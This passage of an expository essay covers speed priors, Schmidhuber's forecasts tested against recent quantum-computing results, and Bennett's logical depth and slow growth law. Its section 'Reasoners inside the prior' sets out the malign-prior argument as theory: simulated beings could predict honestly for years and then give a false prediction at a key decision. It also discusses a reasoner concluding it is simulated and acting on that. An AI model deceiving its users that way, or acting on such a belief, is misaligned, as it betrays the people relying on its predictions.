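The adversarial sequence against Vovk's predictor doesn't contradict the predictor's guarantee, for a similar reason. The sequence is computable in polynomial time, but it must exceed one of the chosen limits, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. For any chosen polynomial, some sources take a larger polynomial amount of time, and the predictor may fail to predict them. S_Kt's guarantee covers all polynomials at once, so one doesn't have to be chosen, but as a result no polynomial-time algorithm can compute S_Kt.

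### Work since 2016

The main questions that Filan and colleagues left open appear to remain unanswered: whether S_Fast predicts random sources well, whether the loss bounds can be improved, and how much time it takes to compute the priors. The known bounds on that time are far apart, since the lower bound rules out only polynomial time while the upper bounds are exponential and doubly exponential.

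Some later researchers have instead asked when efficient prediction is possible at all, which depends on whether one-way functions exist. Others restrict the class of sequences to make prediction faster. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) notes that few algorithms are fast and also guarantee nearly perfect prediction on a rich class of deterministic sequences. It gives polynomial-time predictors for highly repetitive sequences, and some of these predictors run in time slightly more than proportional to the length of the data. One draws on LZ77, a compression method that replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) extends the approach and finds a trade-off between a predictor's efficiency and the range of sequences it can learn.

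## Should an ideal reasoner count computation time against a hypothesis?

A reasoner with unlimited computing power does not need to save time, so it should penalize slow hypotheses only if they are less likely to be true. The physical universe is the best available test case, because Schmidhuber used the speed prior to make predictions about physics, and some of the relevant evidence has since been collected.

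### Schmidhuber's forecasts

In a 1969 book, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that the universe is a computation running on something like a cellular automaton. Schmidhuber adopts this thesis and adds a way to compute the universe without knowing its laws. *The New AI* describes a very short program that runs all possible programs in parallel. The first program gets every second step, the next gets every second remaining step, and so on. The 100th program runs about 2^100 times slower than it would alone, but this factor stays the same however much output it produces.

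If Zuse was right, one of these programs computes our universe. A machine with limited resources gets further with histories that take few steps, so observers should expect to find themselves in one of those histories. Schmidhuber's postulate assigns a total probability of at most about 1/t to all histories that take more than t steps. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he supports it by observing that most of the data ordinary computers produce takes microseconds to compute, and very little takes days. This is weak support, because the people who choose what those computers run have limited patience.

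Schmidhuber drew four forecasts from the assumption that something like the speed prior generated our universe:

- **Duration.** The universe will not last many times longer than it already has. The chance that it lasts 2^n times longer is at most 2^-n.
- **Randomness.** Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron or the results of measuring entangled particles, come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists should try to discover.
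- **Quantum computing.** Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need exponentially growing resources in interfering "parallel universes".
- **Random inputs.** Algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well in practice.

In the later lecture on Serious Science, he accepts that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, but he still expects universal quantum computers, the kind that could break cryptographic codes, to disappoint.

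### Duration and randomness

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so by the duration forecast it has at most about one chance in a thousand of reaching 14 trillion years. Nobody can check this soon, and the forecast assumes that later periods take about as much computation as earlier ones. If the early universe took far more, a long future would add little to the total computation, and the one-in-a-thousand limit would not follow.

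*The New AI* concedes that the randomness forecast is "verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable" within a time fixed in advance. No known feasible test can distinguish the output of the cryptographic generator behind the fourth test string from coin flips. If neutrons decayed according to such a generator, the decay times would pass every statistical test physicists could run. Further passed tests are therefore only weak evidence against the forecast. A single confirmed pattern in the decay times would strongly support it, but none is known.

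The correlations found in experiments on entangled particles rule out any generator that works separately at each particle, unless it also influences which measurements the experimenters choose. Schmidhuber's forecast allows for this, since he expects the hidden regularity to be nonlocal. Some recent quantum experiments certify that their output is random, but the certificates depend on assumptions about the device's computing power. Those assumptions do not limit a machine that computes the whole universe, including the device.

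The forecast about random inputs is hard to reconcile with the one about randomness. If physical noise comes from a generator as good as the cipher, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from true randomness, so algorithms that use the noise should scale as well as theory predicts. They would scale worse only if the generator were weak enough for its patterns to affect ordinary algorithms, and then physicists should be able to detect those patterns too.

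### Quantum computers

The forecast that large quantum computations should fail is much easier to test. It assumes that a classical machine computes our universe and that long computations are improbable. Describing the joint state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, can take 2^n numbers, so each extra qubit can double the work of simulating a quantum computer on a classical one.

Claims that quantum processors have outperformed classical computers have a mixed record. In 2019 a 53-qubit processor spent 200 seconds on a sampling task that, by one estimate, would have taken a classical computer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* how better classical methods cut the classical time to days, then to minutes, and finally produced better samples faster than the processor had.

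In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit computation that was beyond leading classical methods, with evidence that the results were accurate. Other researchers soon found a classical method for it that exploited the qubits' arrangement in a line. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, therefore used a ring of 64 qubits, and noted that better classical methods might catch up. In November Qiu and colleagues reproduced this experiment and an earlier 70-qubit one on eight graphics processors. Fidelity in the table measures how close the sampled state is to the ideal one, where 1 is a perfect match.

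| Experiment | IBM processor | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits | 1,726 samples in 1,950 seconds, fidelity about 0.37 | 1,726 samples in 1,265 seconds, exact |
| 64 qubits | 1,389 samples in 870 seconds, fidelity at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples in 864 seconds, fidelity at least 0.908 |

The checks that made the 64-qubit result trustworthy also made it easier to simulate, because operations that are hard for classical computers could go only where the checks would not detect them. Those places were mostly near the end of the circuit, where such operations add little classical work.

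Other results still stand. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, ran less structured circuits on 61 qubits. They estimate that a classical computer needs about 10^22 operations to compute one number describing a single possible output, which would take nearly three hours at 10^18 operations per second. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that such experiments show an advantage despite their noise, but that loopholes remain in scaling them up and verifying them.

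Even an undisputed quantum advantage at 70 qubits would hardly test Schmidhuber's forecast. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. If the machine computing the universe has taken that many steps, it could easily handle the 10^21 numbers that describe 70 qubits. A brute-force simulation would approach that limit at about 400 qubits, since 2^400 is roughly 10^120.

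Computing reliably with 400 qubits requires error correction, which spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones. The physicist John Preskill (2026) calculates that if one physical operation in a thousand fails, a standard code needs 361 physical qubits, plus about as many helper qubits, to reduce a logical qubit's error rate to one in 10^11. Four hundred logical qubits would then take about 290,000 physical ones. Current processors have 100 to 150 physical qubits and, according to Preskill (2025), can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, while broadly useful machines will need to perform billions or trillions.

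Progress is nonetheless fast. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Helios, a Quantinuum processor. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who expects a scaled-up version to become useful with "less than a million physical qubits". According to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026), Quantinuum also reported in December a universal fault-tolerant computation in which a classical processor worked out the errors as they happened.

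The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used to wonder whether scalable quantum computing might be impossible. He wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that by December 2025 this doubt could "barely be heard". The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since 2006 that noise will prevent scalable quantum computing, and he still defends this view in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026). Kalai's prediction has not failed yet, but the trend is against it.

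Schmidhuber never said at what size quantum computers should stop working, so no particular result would clearly refute his forecast. A comment under another post by Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, describes a rival to standard quantum mechanics in which the exponential advantage of code-breaking algorithms stops growing at 1,000 perfect qubits. That limit may be testable within five years.

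If quantum computers with thousands of logical qubits succeed, they will refute the combination of three assumptions: that a classical machine computes the universe, that a computation's probability falls roughly as 1/t with its running time t, and that the machine has no fast classical method for the same tasks. The time penalty depends on the choice of machine, so someone could keep it by measuring time on a quantum machine, but that prior would no longer predict that quantum computing fails. If Kalai is right about noise, quantum computers will disappoint for a reason unrelated to how much work the universe takes to compute.

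### Laws and objects

The main philosophical objection to a time penalty is that Occam's razor limits the number and complexity of laws, not how much they produce. *The New AI* itself gives the example of the theory of gravitation, which implies that apples fall on planets in other galaxies. Nobody can check this, but everyone believes it because a separate law for distant apples would make the theory more complicated.

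A program that prints every member of a set can even be shorter than one that prints a single member. For example, a program of under 100 bits can print every million-bit string, but printing almost any particular one of them alone takes a program of about a million bits. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist’s View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applied this idea to physics and suggested that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing ours alone.

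A logarithmic time penalty is much milder than a rule against extra objects. If a hundred billion galaxies take a hundred billion times as much work as one, they add only 37 bits to Kt, which is probably fewer than a program would need to leave the others out. The same holds for regions beyond the cosmic horizon, whose light will never reach us. If the whole universe is a million times larger than the part we can see, the invisible part adds 20 bits. A program could save work by deleting each galaxy as the expansion of space carries it out of reach, but the instructions for doing so would probably take more than 20 bits. The time penalty clearly favours a program that stops at the horizon only if the universe is infinite, or larger than the visible part by an enormous factor such as 2^1,000.

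The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is a harder case. In the textbook account, the Schrödinger equation governs a system until a measurement, when a separate collapse rule selects one outcome. Everett dropped the collapse rule. The resulting theory is simpler, and every outcome happens in some branch of the world.

Suppose the data are the results of n quantum coin tosses. A program with collapse contains the equation, the collapse rule and n bits for the results. A many-worlds program contains the equation and n bits that identify the branch to print. If the collapse rule takes 100 bits, many-worlds is 100 bits simpler by K. But a many-worlds program that computes all 2^n branches takes about 2^n times as long, which adds n bits to its Kt. After 100 tosses the two programs have equal Kt, and after 1,000 tosses collapse is 900 bits simpler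 by Kt. The many-worlds program could save time by skipping the other branches, but the instructions for skipping them would do what the collapse rule does.

The two programs print the same results and neither can predict the next toss, so here the time penalty affects only beliefs about what exists unobserved. The penalty does affect predictions when branches interfere, as in a quantum computer.

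Supporters of a time penalty reply that it is not obvious why a program that does more computation should get equal weight. In the discussion *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance*, one participant considers a program that simulates two people, using twice as much computation for the second as for the first. The participant suggests that the first person "should in some sense exist twice as much". M gives programs of equal length equal weight because it is defined by feeding random bits to a machine with unlimited time. Occam's razor alone does not justify assuming such a machine, but there is no direct evidence for a machine that limits its steps either.

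A better argument for M is that it is the safer choice for prediction. M gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a computable rival gives them, and the fraction depends only on the length of a program for the rival. Speed priors are computable, so if the world follows one of them, a reasoner who uses M loses at most a fixed number of bits in total, perhaps about a thousand. But a reasoner who uses a speed prior in a world that is slow to compute can lose without limit. For example, a sequence can be built so that the prior mispredicts every bit, while a reasoner who uses M soon learns to predict it. This argument applies to long-run prediction with unlimited computing power, and it does not settle whether the unseen branches or galaxies exist.

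### Belief and budget

A reasoner with limited time may decline to run a slow hypothesis without thinking it false. In the earlier example, program A would run for decades, while program B is 30 bits longer but finishes almost at once. A reasoner who believes M and needs an answer today has to use B's prediction, even while thinking A is probably right.

The reasoner's other choices show whether it considers A unlikely or just lacks the time to run it. If someone offered a computer that could run A in a minute, a reasoner who believes M would gladly pay for A's prediction. A reasoner who believes S_Kt, which strongly favours B, would see little reason to run A even for free. Until it can run A, the reasoner who believes M should also bet cautiously on B's predictions, because it considers A much more likely and A may disagree with them.

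The gap between the priors becomes enormous for some very short programs. The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can run, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. With two symbols and five states, the machine's rules take about 46 bits to write down, and an online collaboration proved in 2024 that the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the rules take about 58 bits. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) before it halts.

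These 12 extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight under M by a factor of about 4,000. Under Kt, the five-state machine's running time adds only 25 bits, but the six-state machine's adds more bits than a power tower of fourteen 10s. People could never collect enough data to overcome that penalty. If such a hypothesis were true, a reasoner using M could give it substantial weight, but one using S_Kt would in effect have ruled it out in advance.

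### Reasoners inside the prior

A short program with enough time could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such beings could influence M's predictions, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a detailed version of the argument.

Suppose someone uses M to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. Our physical laws may have a short description, but the instructions for finding one person's keyboard are probably long. Another program simulates a different, simpler universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that people elsewhere use M to make decisions. They simulate our universe, find the typing and write it to a place in their world that a short program would read, such as a particular cell sampled at regular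 intervals. If their universe and this output channel take fewer bits to describe than our universe and the keyboard's location, M gives their program more weight. The inhabitants can then predict correctly for years and give a false prediction when it serves their aims.

Xu estimates that a universe that gives rise to such beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. In one example, the rules, starting pattern and output channel for the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, take about 16 bytes. The observations that identify an important decision would total at least a million bytes, so a program that specifies a short universe could still be competitive. The beings can also focus on the cases that matter to them, which gains them about 30 to 40 bits if they care about one in a million to one in a billion universes and one in a thousand decisions within those. The false prediction adds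 nothing to the program's length because it results from the beings' reasoning.

The guarantee for M limits this influence, since the beings cannot keep causing prediction errors forever if an honest program also predicts the data. But for an honest program of a million bytes, the limit is about 5.5 million errors, and a single error in an important decision could be enough for the beings to succeed.

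One objection is that the beings could not do what the argument requires. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) points out that M is uncomputable, so strictly speaking, no one inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does. The argument would have to concern people who use approximations of M, and the beings would have to predict which approximations those people use. The objection is weaker for speed priors, because a program can compute them, though very slowly.

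*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes another objection. If M is the right way to form beliefs and it assigns a high probability to our being in someone's simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously, and there is no attack to defend against. Wyeth later moved somewhat towards Christiano's view. The objection is only as strong as the case for M, and someone who finds its conclusion absurd may take that as a reason to doubt that a prior should ignore running time.

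The beings have to evolve, discover their physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything, but a time penalty counts little against them because it is logarithmic. If their history takes 10^120 steps, S_Kt adds about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. An honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning incurs about the same penalty. A faster program that models only the person and the room avoids most of the penalty, but may need a million bytes of extra description. S_Fast counts length twice, which puts this longer program at an even greater disadvantage.

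To offset a million bytes, the beings' history would have to take about 2^8,000,000 steps. That is possible in the Game of Life example, since nobody knows how long an eight-byte starting pattern would take to produce intelligent life, or whether it ever would. But Xu notes that a universe where intelligent beings appear quickly could still dominate a speed prior.

A review posted under Xu's essay argues that a time penalty would fail even if it excluded every program that simulates such beings. A capable reasoner could work out in general terms what kinds of civilisation are common in simple universes and what they would want, without simulating any of them in detail. It could then conclude that it is probably in one of their simulations and act accordingly. The review attributes the problem to hypotheses that directly predict the reasoner's own observations. These hypotheses must explain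 why the reasoner occupies its particular place in the world, and being in a simulation is a simple explanation.

Xu also considers a defence that does not involve time, in which precise historical details determine the universal machine that defines the prior. The beings could then target a particular version of the prior only by simulating our history in great detail. This would work only if such simulations required a lot of computation in every universe where beings might attempt them, and if beings in different universes could not share the work.

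## Logical depth and the slow growth law

A speed prior makes running time part of a hypothesis's probability. The physicist Charles Bennett treated running time separately, as a measure of an object's logical depth, which is roughly the time needed to produce the object from one of its shortest programs. According to Semenov and colleagues, Gregory Chaitin first described the idea in print in 1977, and Bennett published his account in 1988.

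Bennett wanted to measure how organised an object is. K does not do this, because it is lowest for perfectly regular things such as crystals and highest for random ones such as gases, with a living cell between the two. Bennett described a deep object as "superficially random but subtly redundant". It has a short description that takes a lot of work to expand. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the example of a table that lists every chess position with only a few pieces as won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine the whole table, but computing it takes a long time. *There is a deep 1-generic set* (Li, 2024) compares a deep object to a mathematics paper, whose theorems follow from basic definitions but might take a long time to rediscover.

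### Why the shortest program is not enough

The simplest definition of depth would be the running time of the shortest program, but that number is unstable. If the slow series for pi has a 300-bit program and the fast series has a 302-bit program, a million bits of pi would have a depth of about 2^1,000,000 steps. On a slightly different machine, the fast program might be shorter, and the depth would drop to about 10^10 steps.

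Bennett therefore also counted programs slightly longer than the shortest. The number of extra bits allowed, s, is the significance level:

depth_s(x) = min { t : some program of at most K(x) + s bits prints x within t steps }

In other words, the depth of x at significance level s is the smallest time limit t at which K^t(x) is at most K(x) + s. In the earlier example, where a 100-bit program takes 2^60 steps and a 120-bit program takes 2^20, the depth is 2^60 when s is below 20 and 2^20 when s is 20 or more.

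Sudden drops like this one can be enormous. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that for some strings of every length, one extra bit of significance reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the length. This happens because no computable time limit covers the running times of all shortest programs. If one did, we could compute K by running every program up to that limit. Some n-bit strings therefore have incomputably large depths at significance zero. At a significance of about n bits, a program that copies the string is short enough to count, so the depth is small. The drop takes about n one-bit steps, so at least one step accounts for at least 1/n of it. Depth at a single significance level can therefore mislead, and it is safer to examine a range of levels.

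A second definition uses the weights from Solomonoff's prior. Let Q(x) be the total weight of all programs that print x and halt, with 2^-L for a program of L bits, and let Q^t(x) be the weight of those that do so within t steps. Depth is then the smallest t for which

Q^t(x) / Q(x) ≥ 2^-s

In the example, the 120-bit program has slightly less than 2^-20 of the total weight, so the depth falls to 2^20 at a significance of 21 bits instead of 20. The weights matter more when a string has many fast programs. A thousand fast programs, each ten bits longer than the shortest program, together weigh about as much as the shortest, although none would count on its own at a significance below ten bits.

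Under Bennett's preferred definition, a string is deep at significance s if every fast program that prints it can be compressed by more than s bits. This is nearly equivalent to the definition by weight. If fast programs have only a tiny share of the weight on x, each of them has a shorter description, which runs the shortest program to get x, searches for the fast programs that print x, and picks out the right one. Conversely, Antunes and colleagues show that if a program that prints x in t steps can be compressed by at most s bits, then programs that finish within t steps have at least a fraction 2^-(s + K(s) + c) of the weight on x, where c is a constant and K(s) is only about as large as the logarithm of s.

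### The depth of the five strings

Nobody knows the exact K of any of the five test strings, so their depths at a significance of a few bits are unknown. If the significance level is at least the length of the practical program, however, that program must qualify, and its running time is an upper limit on the depth. For the coin flips, K is almost certainly close to a million bits, so a significance of about 100 bits is enough for the copying program to qualify.

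| String (one million bits) | Significance level, in bits | Depth at most, in steps or operations |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 | 10^6 |
| Coin flips | 100 | 10^6 |
| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 2,000 | 10^8 |
| Binary digits of pi | 500 | 10^10 |
| Rule 30, centre column | 300 | 10^12 |

A long string of zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity (K) and a long string of coin flips has very high K, but both are shallow. A tiny program prints the zeros about as fast as any machine could write them. No program for the coin flips is much shorter than one that stores the whole string and prints it, and that program also runs fast.

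The generator's output is also fairly shallow, because depth, like K^t, counts the time to run a program but not the time to find it. A short program for a string can therefore be very hard to find even when the string is not deep.

Pi has only modest depth compared with what is mathematically possible, though it is often given as an example of depth and Bennett mentioned its digits alongside the human body. The fastest known algorithms compute n bits of pi in time proportional to n, up to powers of log n. Pi is still deeper than a string of zeros, since computing its digits seems to take more work than copying them.

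Rule 30 would be the deepest of the five if running the automaton is the fastest way to obtain its centre column. Its depth would then be between 10^11 and 10^12 steps at any significance from 300 bits to more than 600,000, which is still only about the square of the string's length. A longer program could save time only by storing much of the string. Nobody has proved that running the automaton is the fastest way, and a fast shortcut with a short program would make the string shallow. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) discusses how depth relates to the absence of such shortcuts.

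### The slow growth law

Under the slow growth law, Bennett's main theorem, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability. In the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he writes that without this result, any definition of organised complexity "would seem problematic".

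For finite strings, the exact statement includes some allowances. Suppose a program q of |q| bits turns x into y in t steps. Then, for a constant c that depends on the machine,

depth at significance s + |q| + c of y ≤ depth at significance s of x + t + c

For example, if s is 10, q has 200 bits and c is 50, then y's depth at 260 bits exceeds x's depth at 10 bits by no more than the running time of q, plus the constant. The significance level must increase somewhat because q may contain up to |q| bits of information that took a long time to compute.

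The proof uses Bennett's preferred definition. Let p be the program whose running time is the depth of x at significance level s, so p prints x and can be compressed by at most s bits. Running p and then q prints y, and takes the sum of their running times. Suppose the depth of y at some significance level s' were greater than this sum. The combined program would then print y in less time than that depth, so it could be compressed by more than s' bits. Decompressing it would recover p, so p could be compressed by more than s' − |q| − c bits. Since p can be compressed by at most s bits, s' must be less than s + |q| + c.

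A random process needs a stronger argument, because the allowance above is useless when a program that tosses a million coins has at least a million bits. Suppose a fraction 2^-k of all coin-toss programs q turned x into something too deep at significance s'. Each combination of p and such a q could be compressed by more than s' bits, so the compressed versions would together have more than 2^s' times the weight of the originals. Since p can be recovered from each of them, the coding theorem implies that p would have a description about s' − k bits shorter than itself. But p can be compressed by at most s bits, so k must be at least s' − s − c. If s is 10, s' is 160 and c is 50, the process has at most one chance in 2^100 of producing an output that is too deep.

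The exception for luck is necessary because coin flips could produce any string, including a deep one. The law also allows depth to grow if a process runs for a long time, and it does not limit how fast depth can disappear, since a program can quickly overwrite a deep string with zeros.

### Infinite sequences and a shorter proof

For infinite sequences, the slow growth law does not need separate allowances for significance and program length. In *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, Bienvenu and Porter (2024) call a sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t, the difference K^t − K grows without bound as longer initial segments are considered. This difference is how much longer the shortest program for a segment is when it must finish within the time limit.

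The halting sequence, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts, is strongly deep. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz explain in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that its first n bits contain only about log n bits of information. If we know how many of the first n programs halt, we can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped and then fill in every bit, but no computable function of n bounds the time this takes.

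No computable or random sequence is strongly deep. For random sequences, Juedes and colleagues use a program that prints an initial stretch from that stretch's shortest program, counts the steps this took, and copies the same number of further bits directly from its input. However slow the first part is, printing the resulting longer stretch of n bits takes time of order n log n, and the program is within a constant number of bits of the shortest one for that longer stretch. Every random sequence has infinitely many such longer stretches.

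The slow growth law for infinite sequences concerns truth-table reductions. A sequence X is truth-table reducible to Y if a program can compute each bit of X from Y within a computable time limit, and the program also meets that limit when given any other sequence in place of Y. The law states that if X is strongly deep and truth-table reducible to Y, then Y is strongly deep too. The time limit can be extremely large as long as it is computable, so the law covers even very slow reductions.

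The slow growth law needs its condition on time because, without a time limit, a program can compute a deep sequence from a shallow one. The binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program halts, are random and therefore shallow. A program with access to these digits can compute the halting sequence, which is strongly deep, but the law implies that it cannot do so within any computable time limit.

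Earlier proofs of the slow growth law for infinite sequences rely on detailed arguments about program lengths. Bienvenu and Porter replaced these with a short argument about weights. Let m(x) be the universal weight of a finite string x, which equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor. Let p be any computable assignment of weights to finite strings with a total of at most one. A sequence is strongly deep exactly when, for every such p, the ratio m(x)/p(x) tends to infinity as x runs through longer and longer prefixes of the sequence.

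Let F be the reduction, which turns stretches of the source Y into stretches of the output X. For any computable weighting p on the source strings, the proof has three steps:

1. Give each output string τ the weight q(τ), the sum of p(σ) over all source strings σ that F turns into τ. Only finitely many σ do so, and a program can list them, so q is computable.
2. Divide the universal weight m(τ) of each output among its sources in proportion to p. Each source σ then receives m(F(σ)) × p(σ) / q(F(σ)).
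3. These shares add up to at most one, because the weights m(τ) do. A program can also approximate the shares from below. The universal weighting m is at least a constant fraction of every weighting with these two properties, so each share is at most a constant times m(σ).

Dividing by p(σ) gives

m(F(σ)) / q(F(σ)) ≤ constant × m(σ) / p(σ)

If X is strongly deep, the left side tends to infinity, so the right side must too. Since this holds for every computable p, Y is strongly deep.

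Bienvenu and Porter also prove that, even with unlimited time, the probability that a sequence of coin flips can be used to compute any strongly deep sequence is zero.

Depth also fits an intuitive idea of usefulness. Juedes and colleagues call a sequence weakly useful if access to it allows programs to compute more than a negligible share of all computable sequences within one fixed computable time limit. They prove that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. The halting sequence is weakly useful, and therefore strongly deep. A random sequence contains far more information than the halting sequence, but in polynomial time it helps only with problems that randomised algorithms can already solve.

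The slow growth law depends on programs having to mark their own end. Moser and Stephan (2015), in *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees*, prove that the law fails without this requirement, because the machine is then given the program's length separately, and that length can carry extra information. They take any sequence and move its kth bit to position 2^(2^k), filling the gaps with zeros. This recoding is easy to reverse, so under the law it should preserve depth. But for some n, the length of a program that spells out n can encode all the bits needed to rebuild the first n bits of the recoded sequence quickly, so the recoded sequence is not deep even if the original was.

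### Building a deep string

Bennett constructs deep strings using the same diagonal argument that separates K^t from K. The construction outputs the alphabetically first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within T steps.

With n = 1,000 and T = 2^10,000, the construction is a program of perhaps 300 bits, since both numbers have short descriptions. No program shorter than 1,000 bits prints the string within T steps, so the string's depth is more than 2^10,000 at every significance level below about 700. The construction runs fewer than 2^1,000 programs for T steps each, so the depth is at most about 2^11,000. Replacing T with a tower of exponents makes the string far deeper and adds only a few bits to the program.

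The 2016 paper *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* points out that the method is limited because its significance level, n − K(T) − O(log n), depends on how easily T can be described. If T were a random 600-bit number, the program would have to contain it, and the significance in the example would fall from about 700 bits to 100. The exact significance level is also uncomputable, because K(T) is.

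The construction is also inefficient, because it can take up to 2^n times as long as the depth it guarantees. According to Bennett, whether a more efficient method exists is related to the open question of whether P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Uncomputability and the choice of machine

No program can compute depth in general, since the definition depends on K. As a search continues, estimates of K can only fall, but estimates of depth can rise or fall. Someone who sees the cipher's output and knows only the copying program would estimate a depth of about 10^6 steps. If they found the seed, their estimate of K would fall by about 998,000 bits. The copying program would then be too long to count at a significance of 2,000 bits, and the estimated depth would rise to 10^8. Finding a faster short program could lower it again.

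Changing the universal machine affects depth by changing program lengths and running times. If program lengths change by at most c bits and running times stay the same, the depth at significance s on one machine lies between the depths at s − c and s + c on the other, as *From Grind to Grasp* notes for a more general measure. A running time of t changes by a factor of order log t between well-designed machines and by more between others.

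Kolmogorov guessed that c might be hundreds of bits for reasonable machines, so a depth at a significance level of 10 bits means little unless the machine is specified. Depth is more robust if it stays high over a wide range of significance levels. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, raising the significance level from 1,000 to 1,500 bits makes almost no difference to the depth.

As with K^t, the dependence on the machine almost disappears when time is measured on the scale of B(k), the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows this for depth. It also proves that this version of depth agrees, up to terms of order log n, with sophistication, which is the length of the part of a string's shortest description that captures its regularities but not its random details. The significance level must be adjusted by a similar amount. However,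 the scale compresses all practical running times into a narrow range near the bottom, so it is little use for separating pi from Rule 30.

### Versions with limited computation

Depth can be made easier to work with by measuring it in bits, as K^t(x) − K(x) for a fixed time limit t. By the earlier estimates of K^t, with a limit of 10^7 steps, the cipher's output, pi and Rule 30 are deep, and the zeros and the coin flips are shallow. Computational depth, a closely related measure based on Q^t, obeys a form of the slow growth law, because a fast random source rarely produces a string with large computational depth. Both measures are uncomputable because they contain K. Replacing K with K^t under a second, longer time limit makes the first measure computable, though usually still impractical to compute.

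In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser went much further and replaced general programs with finite-state transducers, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states that turn an input string into an output string as they read it. They measure the shortest input from which a transducer with a description of at most k bits can produce a given string. A sequence is finite-state deep if, for every k, some larger limit on description size shortens the input needed for infinitely many of its prefixes by at least a fixed fraction of the prefix's length.

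The slow growth law holds for finite-state depth when the transducer loses no information. Another transducer can then invert it, and attaching either one to an existing machine adds only a constant number of bits to that machine's description. Any savings in describing the output therefore carry over to the source, apart from a constant factor. Doty and Moser also prove that finite-state deep sequences exist.

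However, these machines cannot detect most of the structure that motivated Bennett. Any sequence in which every block of digits appears with the frequency expected from coin flips is finite-state shallow. One example is the sequence formed by writing the binary numbers one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The digits of pi would be another if they have this property, as most mathematicians expect.

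Doty and Moser's second version, polynomial-time depth, is based on how well a fast predictor can guess whether each string belongs to a given set. A set is deep if giving predictors more polynomial time always improves their guesses. This version also has a slow growth law, and a time-limited form of the halting problem is deep under it. However, Moser (2010) points out in *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* that the predictors must guess whether each string belongs without seeing the answers for earlier strings.

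Moser's version uses polynomial-time compressors that can read the sequence. A sequence is deep if, for every such compressor, another one compresses it better by more than any chosen multiple of the logarithm of the length. The slow growth law holds only for a narrow class of polynomial-time transformations, which must keep the length almost unchanged and never map two different inputs to the same output. But Moser can prove that deep sequences exist without assumptions about P versus NP or one-way functions, at least if the improvement is required at infinitely many lengths instead of all large ones.

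In one example, Moser goes through all strings in order and writes 1 for each string x of length n whose Levin complexity Kt is at least n + log n, and 0 for every other string. The strings marked 1 are random in Levin's sense and therefore shallow. But Moser proves that the list of 0s and 1s is deep when linear-time compressors are compared with polynomial-time ones. A polynomial-time machine can rebuild the list by running all short programs up to their step limits, while a linear-time machine cannot compress it nearly as well.

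## Inferring a long history from an object's structure

Bennett wanted to use depth as evidence about an object's past. A fossil is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution, whereas a single hammer blow explains the matching surfaces of broken glass. He treats the programs that print an object's description x as rival explanations of the object. Suppose someone runs a random program and reports only that it printed x and halted. The probability that it finished within t steps is Q^t(x)/Q(x), the ratio that defines depth by weight. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett rejects the hypothesis that x arose within t steps if this ratio is below 2^-s, because such an origin would be less likely than getting s tails in a row from a fair coin.

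The definition by compressibility leads to nearly the same conclusion. Every fast program for a deep object contains at least s unnecessary bits, and *What Increases When a Self-Organizing System Organizes Itself* calls these bits ad hoc assumptions.

For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program prints x in 2^80 steps, which takes about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. The only other candidate is a 1,050-bit program that takes 2^20 steps, or about a millisecond, so s is 50. Weighting the programs by length alone makes the slow one 2^50 times as probable as the fast one, so the probability that x arose quickly is about one in 10^15.

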